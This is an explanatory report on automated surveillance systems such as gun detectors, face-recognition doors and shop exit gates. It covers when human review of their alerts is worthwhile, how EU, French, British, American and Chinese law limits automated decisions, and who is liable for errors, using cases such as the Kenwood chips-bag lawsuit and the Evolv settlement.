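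At Kenwood High School the reviewers had enough time and correctly cancelled the alert, but their decision did not reach the principal, who then set off the police response. *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a guide from CPNI, which advised British infrastructure operators on security, recommends that everyone on the team share the same accurate picture of an incident, because people who lose track of it make wrong assumptions. The simplest protection is to send an alert only to the reviewer until the reviewer has approved it. An owner should also calculate s from the harmful actions that a check prevented, not from the alerts that reviewers cancelled, because the second measure would count Kenwood as a success.

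Owners can measure the first two failures by mixing staged alerts with real ones, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. If reviewers approve 18 of 20 staged true alerts, m is about 10%. Donald's pictures did not make operators more alert to real events, but the owner here only wants to know the error rate. To find the third failure, the exercise has to include the people who would act on the alert, and if they carry guns, they need to know it is an exercise.

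### The case for acting without a check

Speed is the usual argument for letting the system act alone. It appears in the rule as D, which depends on what else in the chain is slow. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues measured an average delay of 36.1 seconds from the camera to the user's phone. According to Hua and colleagues, people usually need five or six seconds to judge a pair of faces without time pressure. Judging an alert may take a little longer, but adding six seconds to 36 lengthens the wait by only a sixth, and faster software would save much more time than dropping the check. The delay is long when the reviewer is away or busy with another alert, so the owner should count the time before the review starts as well as the review itself.

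Some actions are worth taking at once, without a human check. A loudspeaker warning to somebody who has stepped onto a railway track loses most of its value within seconds, and a mistaken warning only confuses a maintenance worker. D is high and C is low, and both are reasons to skip the check. The same alert can stop the trains only after an operator has checked it, unless a train is already close.

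The argument from consistency has more evidence behind it. *The Human Ceiling*, a paper by the supplier Ambient AI, points out that people's attention fades within 15 to 30 minutes and cites a 1973 experiment in which detection fell from about 84% with nine monitors to 64% with sixteen. The participants were watching prison cameras, and they did no better with four monitors than with nine. These findings are a good reason to let software choose what an operator looks at. They are much less relevant to whether the operator should then confirm the alert, which requires a few seconds of attention to one picture.

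The case for automation is stronger in face matching, where the machine alone beat the person and the machine together. Hua's participants got an average of about 16 of the 78 pairs wrong even with the system's help. At most six of those can have been the system's own errors, so participants must have rejected at least ten of its 72 right answers, or about one in seven. Under the rule, with p = 0.923, no penalty for delay and equal weight for right and wrong actions, the check loses at least 0.13 and could gain at most 0.08, even if people caught every error. A check by untrained people would therefore make such a system worse.

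That result depends on the machine being right more than nine times out of ten. It may hold for a passport gate with good photographs, but fewer than 1% of the gun alerts that Omnilert forwarded to Baltimore County needed the police. A reviewer who wrongly rejected one in seven of the genuine alerts would still prevent far more harm than they caused, unless the delay removed nearly all of the benefit. Consistency can also do harm, because a system that confuses a customer with a listed thief may do so on every visit, whereas the next employee may see the difference.

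Training may improve the human check. Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, had 30 people look for abnormal behaviour in a 20-minute video of a crowd. With help from a detector, untrained viewers were faster and found more but also made more mistakes, while trained viewers found more without making more mistakes. The experiment was small. Every participant also worked without the detector first and with it two weeks later, apparently on the same video, so practice may explain some of the gain.

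Advocates can also argue that a system acting alone protects privacy, since no employee sees the pictures. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe a research system that destroys each image after processing it and follows people by a description that humans cannot interpret. Nobody could confirm an alert from such a system, and a person wrongly locked out could not use the picture to prove the mistake. Methods that hide people's appearance can also be less accurate, as Rahimi Ardabili's stick figures were, in which case the system wrongly acts against more people.

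Reviewers can check alerts without watching everyone. The hypothetical school district with 7,000 cameras has 84 false alerts a day. If a reviewer watches ten seconds of video for each, that is 14 minutes a day out of 84,000 hours of recording. When the software mistakes a student for a gunman, the student loses far less privacy if a stranger watches a ten-second clip than if the police search them.

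## Which decisions the law lets a system make alone

A shop or school that lets its system act without a human check may break the law, even if it has good reasons. In the European Union, two laws set most of the limits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act of June 2024 regulates the software itself, but its main duties for surveillance systems do not start until December 2027.

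### The EU rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation takes a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The organisation may take such a decision only under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
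- An EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the second, the law that authorises the decision must provide the safeguards. If the decision relies on face recognition, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

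An employee's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the employee has the authority and competence to change it, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in February 2018. The Baltimore County officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert would meet that test, but an operator who approves every alert without looking at it would not.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection,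 because the lender usually cannot explain how the agency reached the score and the agency would not have to.

A weapon alert resembles a SCHUFA score in that one company's software produces it and somebody else acts on it. If the police always sent officers in response to a supplier's alert, a lawyer could argue that the alert was the decision. Whether that argument succeeded would depend partly on how the people in between behave. Omnilert's monitoring staff discard nearly everything the software flags, so they don't simply follow it. An alert also differs from SCHUFA's score because it describes a few seconds of video, whereas the score was a prediction about a named person that determined whether she got a contract. The ruling does not settle whether a court would treat them alike.

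The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted guidelines on video devices in January 2020. Much of their effect on automated doors comes from limiting when a system may scan faces at all, a question that arises before Article 22. A private company that uses face recognition, even for security, will in most cases need explicit consent from everyone the camera scans. In one of the Board's examples, a building that admits people by their faces has to let visitors start the scan themselves, for instance by pressing a button, and offer another way in, such as a badge.

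An allow list can meet these conditions, but a watch list hardly can, because thieves will not consent and the camera has to scan all the other customers to find them.

### A siren, a refused entry and a closed gate

A siren normally falls outside Article 22 because it is brief, has no particular target and does not change anybody's rights. The recorded voice at the warehouse gate is aimed at one person, but its effect is also slight. An automatic police call is a harder case, because officers may detain somebody. They have to make that decision themselves when they arrive, so whether Article 22 applies again depends on whether they draw strongly on the alert.

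The effect of a refused entry depends on what the person loses. The relevant factors in the 2018 guidelines are whether a decision changes someone's circumstances or choices, whether its effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. Being turned away once from a convenience store, with another open nearby, probably isn't serious enough to meet this test. A lasting ban from the only supermarket in a village probably is, as is a lock that keeps people out of their own home or workplace. Most shop bans lie somewhere between these cases, and the guidelines give no dividing line.

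In February 2020 the administrative court in Marseille, France, annulled the region's plan to try face recognition gates at two high schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. Pupils and parents would have signed a consent form, but the court did not consider that free consent, since pupils are under the school's authority. It also found that the region had not shown why badges and ordinary cameras would be inadequate. The plan was stopped before anyone had to decide how significant it was to refuse a pupil entry.

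A closed exit gate is the least settled of the three. A supermarket can argue that the gate delays people for a few seconds and that staff open it on request, so Article 22 does not apply and the gate only has to comply with the GDPR's general rules. A shopper can answer that the gate restricts their freedom to leave, which the law protects even for short periods, and that in Woden it did so for two minutes. If the shopper is right, the supermarket needs one of the exceptions to Article 22, and none fits well. Somebody who buys nothing has no contract with the shop, and walking in is not explicit consent.

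An employee with a release switch does not solve this problem, because the gate has already kept someone out by the time the employee reacts. The switch may satisfy the duty to offer human intervention, but only if it works at once. A complaints address would not help someone standing at the gate.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. That would make it easier to justify using an automated gate on paying customers, but not on people who leave without buying.

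### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. The term covers systems that compare the faces of passers-by with a stored list while they are still there. The police may use these systems to look for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed offences that carry a sentence of at least four years. The country must also have passed a law that allows this. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start and apply for approval within 24 hours. The police may not make a decision that harms somebody legally based only on the system's output.

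The ban does not cover a shop that searches for shoplifters on its own behalf. The Act would instead class the shop's system as high-risk, which requires testing, records and human oversight. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, some police software, safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that monitor employees' performance and behaviour. Gun detectors, line-crossing alerts and supermarket gates are not on the list. Some may still qualify because of where an owner uses them, but many will not.

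Whether a door is high-risk can depend on how customers behave in front of it, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement". At Jacksons, a sign told customers to look at the camera, so a European shop with the same door could argue that its customers are actively involved. Accepting that argument would be odd, because customers cannot get in without looking and the software still searches the same watch list.

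Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and can override or stop it. It also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A lock that refuses a listed face by itself would break this rule. So would a petrol station where a lone night cashier acts on a match, unless a remote centre supplies the second person. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

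The second reviewer prevents some mistakes and causes others. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm a false match 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but at least one will reject a true match 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). That is a good trade-off for a shop. But the reviewers see the same two pictures and the same answer from the machine, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will help less than these figures suggest.

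Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started in August of that year.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time face recognition by police, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when software sorts them into categories by their faces or reads their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including Article 14 and the two-person rule | 2 December 2027 |
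| The same duties for AI that is a safety part of products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require a human check on a private shop's watch list, and the GDPR is the main protection. Systems already in use by then remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

### Alerts only: the French trial

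France has a stricter rule for the software it tested at the Olympics. Under the law of 19 May 2023, the software may only detect predetermined events and report them to an operator. It may not process biometric data, recognise faces or link automatically to police files, and according to Clubic, only the operator may decide what happens next. A siren or lock that responded directly to these alerts would therefore be unlawful, even if it met one of the exceptions in Article 22.

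The law also limits what the software may analyse. After looting in several cities on 17 October 2026, police could not use it to search recordings for suspects, because the law only allows it to detect events as they happen. They also could not use it at that day's demonstrations, because the law covers sporting, recreational and cultural events but not protest marches.

The trial was supposed to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the software, recalled this reason in a submission to the Council. A law of March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to the end of 2027.

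### Nice and the parked cars

Nice wanted to use similar software outside the trial. Its system detected vehicles parked illegally in front of schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected the city in April 2023, ordered it in November 2024 to submit an impact assessment, and concluded in May 2025 that the law did not permit the system. Nice asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that opinion.

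Nice's main argument was that French law already allows cameras on public roads for purposes that include protecting public buildings and detecting traffic offences, so software that analyses their images should also be lawful. The Conseil d'État (2026) rejected this on 30 January 2026. It held that, without an express provision, permission to film does not include permission to analyse the images systematically and automatically. Nice also argued that its system was not high-risk under the AI Act, but the court found that this made no difference because no French law authorised the processing.

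The software in Nice looked for cars and left the response to the police, so the harm from a mistake was probably small. The Conseil d'État still ruled against it. Under Article 22, a system can be lawful if a person really makes the decision, but the Conseil d'État objected to the analysis that comes before any decision. According to Clubic (2026), other towns with similar plans for parking or traffic will probably have to suspend them. The ruling concerns cameras that film public roads, so it does not directly affect software that monitors a fenced warehouse yard.

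### The RIPOST law

On 18 August 2026 France enacted RIPOST, a broad public-order law that extended the Olympic trial to the end of 2030. It also allowed the trial in buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious attacks on people, and in their surroundings. Previously only events and the transport serving them qualified. The interior minister has to publish a list of the new sites, and in October 2026, according to Clubic, lawyers were still waiting for it. According to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026), the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, has mentioned airports, the Gare du Nord in Paris and Marseille's Saint-Charles station.

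Under the text that deputies voted on in July (Assemblée nationale, 2026), an authorisation for an event lasts at most a month and is renewable. Where the danger comes from exceptional circumstances, the limit is three months, also renewable. At sites permanently at risk, the software could have run for as long as the camera permit, normally five years in France.

In its 14 August ruling on the law, the Constitutional Council limited each authorisation to three months, renewable, according to Clubic. La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* does not list the cameras among the provisions the Council struck down, so the limit is probably one of the six conditions the Council attached to its approval. Under the July text, one authorisation could have covered a station from January 2027 until the trial ends. Covering the same period will now take 16 consecutive authorisations, and the prefect,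 the state's local representative, must give reasons for each.

Opponents doubt that this limit will restrain anyone. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) argues that the permission is almost permanent because authorities can renew it indefinitely, and that they interpret the required risk very broadly, finding it at Taylor Swift concerts, Paris Saint-Germain matches and a music awards ceremony. The group calls the series of extensions a "strategy of small steps" that prevents a real public debate. The objection is persuasive for large stations, where the threat of terrorism persists, so the reasons for the first authorisation will probably justify the next fifteen. The limit should matter more at a site with one short-lived threat.

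In the Senate's debate in May, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software "an indispensable tool" and said it only helped operators who face many screens, Public Sénat reports. Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, one of the two senators who had reviewed the trial, replied that the software did not work for detecting crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects. She accused the government of making the system permanent under another name. Green senator Thomas Dossus objected to entrusting public space to algorithms and foreign companies.

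Nuñez's argument is a good answer to the fear that a machine will decide whom the police stop, but a much weaker one to Dossus's complaint that software analyses everybody. On usefulness, the trial's results support Nuñez for intrusions and overcrowding, and de La Gontrie for most of the rest. The supporters' best case may be the 2030 Games, since the software was first authorised for a short event with huge crowds.

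The law still does not cover shops. Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, has proposed a trial of software that detects theft in shops. The version in his *Amendement N° CL26* closely follows the Olympic model. The software could not use biometric data and could only issue alerts, and no individual decision could be based on an alert alone. Midy tried to add the proposal to RIPOST, but the committee of deputies and senators that settled the final text dropped it. La Quadrature du Net reports that many French shops use such software anyway, although the Conseil d'État and the CNIL consider it illegal. A separate bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), would allow the general use of algorithmic video surveillance. It reached the Senate in May 2026.

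### Britain after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, and its rules on such decisions took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, provided it informs the person, hears their objections and offers them human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British supermarket therefore no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent for an automatic exit gate. A shopper who showed that the gate restricts their freedom would now be entitled to those safeguards, but the restriction would not make the gate unlawful.

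Decisions that rely on sensitive data, including face recognition data, are still subject to a stricter rule, similar to the European one. The door of the Wantage beer cave should fall outside that rule because its software estimates customers' ages without identifying them.

The Act created a new legal ground for using personal data to prevent crime. A company that relies on it does not have to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected, as it usually would, but it may not take significant decisions by machine alone. A shop that wants to turn away suspected thieves automatically therefore has to use another ground and do the weighing.

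British police use live face recognition without a statute written for it. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. As in Nice, an officer had to check each match before anyone intervened, but this did not make the system lawful.

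### American states and cities

The United States has no general federal rule on automated decisions, so the law on a shop's automated door depends on where the shop is. Portland bans face recognition in shops. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to give written notice and get a written release before scanning somebody's face, which is unrealistic for a shop whose door scans every passer-by. New York City requires only a sign at the entrance.

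Washington State has had a biometrics law since 2017, but it exempts systems that serve a "security purpose", which it expressly defines to include preventing shoplifting. The law therefore does little to help a customer whom the Jacksons door in Tacoma wrongly keeps out.

California comes closest to Article 22. Its new privacy regulations give people rights over technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions, and businesses have to comply from January 2027. The regulations define these as decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. An earlier draft also included access to essential goods such as groceries, medicine and fuel, but the final version left them out, so it does not cover a supermarket that turns somebody away by machine. The list gives shops more certainty than the European test of significance, but it omits cases that may matter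 a great deal to the person refused entry.

New York State banned face recognition in schools in September 2023, after a dispute over a system in Lockport. The ban does not cover software that detects guns without recognising anyone. State laws on gun detection have mostly dealt with funding. Missouri, for example, has offered schools matching grants for firearm detection software that the federal government has designated as anti-terrorism technology. That designation applies to the product and does not settle who should check an alert or whether doors may lock before someone has checked it.

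### China's rules on face recognition doors

China has detailed rules on doors controlled by face recognition. Housing estates had installed face recognition at their gates, sometimes as the only way in. Since August 2021, an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court has allowed residents who do not agree to it to insist on another reasonable method. National measures that took effect on 1 June 2025 extend the principle by barring organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify people if another method would achieve the same purpose.

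China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and to refuse decisions made by a machine alone. The right to refuse resembles Article 22, but a person has to use it, whereas the Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. Someone shut out of a building may not know that software made the decision. The rule about another way in is more useful to them, because they can use a key or a card without having to prove anything first. These protections are much weaker against the state, whose public security cameras may identify people without their consent.

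## Who answers for a wrong decision

The limits on automated decisions do not settle who has to pay, apologise or change something after a mistake. Up to six parties make the choices that lead to a single siren, police call or closed gate, sometimes years apart. Anyone seeking compensation has to find out which choice caused the mistake, usually with less information than any of those parties.

### What each party controls

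| Party | What it controls | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Training data, the default threshold, what buyers learn about the limits | The software only reports a possibility, and the customer decides what to do |
| Installer | Connections, settings and tests on site | It installed what the customer ordered |
| Site owner | Which cameras run the software, the event rule, who receives alerts | It relied on the maker's claims |
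| Monitoring company | Whether an alert goes any further | It had one picture and a few seconds, and the site had the last word |
| Staff on site | Cancelling an alert, passing it on, opening a door | They trusted the alert, or nobody had trained them |
| Police | Whether to come, and how to treat the people they find | They acted on what the caller told them |

One company can have two roles. At Kenwood, Omnilert made the detector and employed the people who approved the alert, a service for which the district budgeted $560,000 a year, according to Matthews. The students allege that the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert, International Business Times UK reports. If so, the picture reached the principal's phone because of a setting the district chose.

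All of these defences can be true at once, because several choices in a row led to the mistake. The police would not have come if Omnilert's staff had discarded the picture, if the district had sent it only to its safety office, if the principal had noticed the cancellation, or if a dispatcher had checked whether the alert was still active. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points".

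In the days after the incident, almost everyone described their own part as correct. The superintendent defended the system, and Omnilert said its involvement had "concluded" once the event showed as resolved. The police said officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. That left the principal's actions in question. The district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer, then said administrators should go to the central security staff, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. If the spokesperson was unsure of the rule, the principal may have been too.

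### Whether automation leaves a responsibility gap

Philosophers disagree about whether machines that learn make this problem worse. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that people answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns from examples can fully foresee its behavior, so in his view it may be unfair to blame either of them, which would leave nobody to answer for what it does.

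Daniel Tigard denies that there is such a gap. He argues that we hold people responsible in several ways, not all of which depend on their having foreseen the mistake. We can ask a company to explain what happened, compensate the victim and change the product. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, has the opposite worry to Matthias. She thinks blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

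Matthias's argument is weak for a detector whose error rate is known. Nobody could have predicted that Omnilert's software would react to that hand that evening, but the company deliberately sets a low threshold and knows that false alerts will follow. It can answer for the error rate without having foreseen the individual error. The argument is stronger for a vision-language model following a rule somebody typed in yesterday, because nobody has measured how often that rule misfires. Even then, people can criticise an owner for connecting an untested rule to a lock.

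Elish's concern applies more directly to surveillance. When an owner adds human confirmation, the person confirming can be blamed for a wrong decision, though they may have had only three seconds and a dark, low-resolution image to judge from. The Kenwood principal is a mixed case because she received the alert only for information, but the students allege that she forwarded a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still valid.

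### The Kenwood lawsuit

The four students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and two law firms represent them. The committee's *Omnilert* lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The officials include the principal and the district's head of school safety, although the latter was one of the three people who correctly cancelled the alert.

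The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that Omnilert was negligent in providing its service. Their claims also include false arrest, false imprisonment and gross negligence. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, also spoke of product liability, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*.

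The plaintiffs want compensation and punitive damages. They are also asking the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detector, or any comparable system, until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it "will respond in court" and stressed that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. The school system and the police declined to comment. No court had ruled on any of the claims by late November 2026.

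To win a negligence claim, the students must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Omnilert can argue that its mistake stopped mattering when the district cancelled the alert, and that the principal's message was a new cause of the harm. The students can answer that Omnilert should have expected somebody to act on a cancelled alert, because the inspector general's investigators found that the cancellation text was easy to overlook on a phone.

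American judges sometimes test whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one in 5,000 forwarded alerts ends in an armed stop that does $500,000 worth of harm. The average harm is then $100 per alert. Sending copies only after the safety office has approved an alert would cost almost nothing. If the gun were real, the principal would hear a minute or two later. That is a drawback, but under the district's procedure the police already wait for the same decision.

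In Maryland, when several defendants cause a single injury, the victim can generally collect the full damages from any one of them, so blaming one another does not help them much. The defendants then divide the amount among themselves.

The claims against the police depend on what the officers knew. In 2000, in *Florida v. J.L.*, the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous call about a young man with a gun at a bus stop was not enough to justify searching him, because the police had no reason to trust the caller. The report from Kenwood was stronger, since it came from a school officer who had a picture. But the students allege that the responding officers also had the picture and did not review it before drawing their guns. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), a trade journalist's summary of the complaint, the officers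 had not seen the cancellation.

Allen's three friends have an additional argument, because the alert concerned an object in one person's hand, and standing next to a suspect does not normally justify a search. Accounts differ on whether officers searched them. The students say officers searched all four, while CBS News, which obtained body camera footage, mentions a search of only one in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

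The students also quote text messages sent after the search. When the resource officer told the principal that the object was a bag of chips, she allegedly replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". Messages like this may influence a jury, but they are weak evidence for punitive damages, because Maryland courts generally require something close to deliberate malice for them. She wrote the messages after the danger was over, and her thanks suggest she had thought the picture needed checking.

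### The Antioch lawsuit

Antonyous Henin, who was 17 when a bullet hit his arm in the Antioch High cafeteria, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed Omnilert's software, on 1 May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies*, his claims include defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation, negligence and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law. The negligence claim against System Integrations concerns how it installed, configured, tested and maintained the system. Henin wants compensation, legal costs and, from Omnilert, triple damages under the consumer law.

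His central allegation is that Omnilert knew but did not disclose that detection is limited by camera placement, distance to the gun, angle, light and whether the weapon is visible at all, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. Any camera system has these limits. The dispute is whether a school district would have learned of them from a company that advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired".

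Henin's lawyers point out that Omnilert changed its website after the shooting. It removed phrases such as "saves lives" and added a warning that the system can produce false alerts, which staff then verify. His lawyers treat this as proof that the company had already known the system's limits. But American courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof of earlier fault, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The new warning also concerns false alerts, whereas at Antioch the software missed a real gun. The deleted promises are better evidence for Henin, since he can compare them with what happened.

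Neither company replied when NewsChannel 5 asked for comment. If Omnilert's chief executive was right that the gun was not visible to the cameras, the software did not fail to recognise it, and the question becomes who decided where the cameras pointed and which of them ran the software. The school district probably had a large part in those decisions, but Henin has not sued it. Tennessee juries can assign part of the fault to someone who is not a defendant, and the defendants then pay only their own share. This gives Omnilert a reason to blame the district that it would not have in Maryland.

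Henin also has to show that a better system or an honest warning would have prevented his injury. He told NewsChannel 5 that the first shot injured him, so an alert could have helped only if a camera had a clear view of the gun before the attacker fired. The cafeteria recordings should show whether one did. His claim about the missing warning depends less on the recordings, because he can argue that a district that understood the system's limits would have bought metal detectors or scanners earlier, and that it did install scanners within days of the shooting.

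Another difficulty is that Tennessee's product liability statute defines a product as a tangible object or goods, and Omnilert can argue that software is neither. By late November 2026, news reports had mentioned no ruling or settlement in the case. Matthews noted that month that nobody had proved the allegations in court.

### The Evolv settlement

A regulator can act against a company that exaggerates what its product can do, without waiting for an injured person to sue. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Evolv, a Massachusetts company whose walk-through scanners screen for weapons at school entrances. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised how reliably the scanners detect weapons. It cited a 2022 attack at a high school in Utica, New York, where a student carried a hunting knife through the scanners in his backpack and, according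 to the police, later stabbed a classmate.

The settlement bars Evolv from making "unsupported claims" about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts, Undark reports. Only some school customers could cancel, and their contracts usually ran for several years. A district that cancels still has to pay for a replacement or do without. Utica's school district replaced the scanners at that high school with ordinary metal detectors. The settlement did nothing for the injured student, who sued Evolv, a contractor, the city and the school district separately.

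The settlement also matters for the Antioch case. The attack there came two months after the FTC had warned that companies must be able to back up their claims about AI, especially claims about children's safety. Omnilert could say that it rewrote its website because of that warning rather than anything it learned from the shooting. That would explain the timing, but it would not make the earlier wording accurate.

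### Gates, locked doors and false imprisonment

A shopper stuck behind an exit gate is usually uninjured and may have little to gain from a negligence claim. False imprisonment fits the situation better. In the law of the United States, Britain and Australia, it means intentionally and completely confining somebody without legal justification, even for a short time. The claim fails if there is another reasonable way out, because the confinement is then not complete. People refused entry, like the customers at Jacksons, cannot use this claim.

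The two kinds of gate failure differ in intent. A supermarket that sets its gates to stay shut for people who have bought nothing intends to hold them, if only until an employee comes. Trapping paying customers because a scanner breaks looks more like carelessness, at least until staff know about the fault and leave the gate closed.

An old Australian case helps the shops. In 1905 a man named Robertson paid a penny to enter a ferry wharf in Sydney, missed the boat and refused to pay another penny to leave through the turnstile, so staff blocked his way. In 1910 the Privy Council, then the highest court for Australian appeals, ruled that this was not false imprisonment, because he had entered on the understanding that he would leave by ferry, and a penny was a reasonable price for leaving another way. A supermarket could similarly argue that customers accept the gate when they walk in, though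 shoppers do not agree to buy anything by entering, and those who find nothing they want have nothing to pay for.

American shops have a second defence, the shopkeeper's privilege, which lets them hold a suspected thief for a reasonable time and in a reasonable manner while staff investigate. California, for example, requires probable cause to believe that the person has taken or is trying to take goods. When a gate closes because there is no record of payment, the shop has no evidence of theft. By the rough calculation for the Australian gates, about 6% of the people they stop would be thieves, far too few to justify holding all of them. The shop would have a stronger defence if an employee had first seen an unscanned item go into a bag.

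### The new European rules on defective products

An EU directive adopted in October 2024 will make it easier to claim against software makers. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under rules from 1985. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the maker was careless.

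How a maker presents its product affects what people may expect of it, so a brochure promising European buyers "unparalleled reliability" could become evidence against the maker. A court can order the maker to disclose technical evidence and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided a defect is at least likely. These powers address the practical part of the gap argument, in which somebody was at fault but the victim cannot find out who.

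The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. If the Coles gate had injured the wheelchair user whose arms it hit, they could have claimed under such a rule. So could a teenager diagnosed with trauma after an armed stop. An innocent customer whom the software mistakes for a thief usually suffers none of these harms.

For that customer, the GDPR is more useful, because it provides compensation for distress when an organisation breaches the regulation. In May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the person has to prove the distress, but that it does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The shop avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. If the shop and its supplier are both responsible, the customer can claim the whole sum from either.

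### What a person needs to contest a decision

All of these claims depend on evidence that the person wrongly stopped does not have. The table compares the evidence that person would need with what the organisations in earlier examples kept or disclosed.

| What the person needs | Why | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | Otherwise they do not know that there is anything to contest | Jacksons and Grocery Outlet put up signs. At Kenwood, an officer remarked "It's the Omnilert" after the search |
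| The clip and the score | They show what the system reacted to | Omnilert declined to give journalists the picture, citing its privacy policy. The police showed it to Allen, and the 90% score appeared in the lawsuit |
| The rule and threshold in force | They show whether the system did what the owner had set | Coles confirmed that its gates stay shut for people who buy nothing, but it has not published the full rule |
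| A log of who saw what, and when | It shows whose decision led to the action | Baltimore County published times to the minute, but could not produce attendance records for its training |
| Somebody who can reverse the action in time | A later apology does not open a gate | Coles staff carry a switch. Jacksons did not answer a journalist's question about appeals |

Telling people about the system is often the weakest point. Brookings, an American research institute, observes that pupils are used to cameras in school corridors and may not realise that AI now analyses the pictures. A customer who finds the door locked cannot learn from a general sign at the entrance that software refused them.

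Privacy rules can harm the people they protect by removing evidence of a mistake. Jacksons said it deleted ordinary customers' pictures within 48 hours, so someone who complained on the third day might find the evidence gone. A better rule would delete the footage of everyone the system let through and keep records of each refusal, closed gate or police call for a few months, in a file that can be opened only after a complaint.

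The AI Act will require something similar for the riskiest systems. From December 2027, software that recognises faces at a distance must record when somebody used it, which list it searched, which pictures produced a match and who checked the result. The owner must normally keep these logs for at least six months. A customer wrongly refused entry could then learn whether two people really checked the match. The duty does not cover gun detectors.

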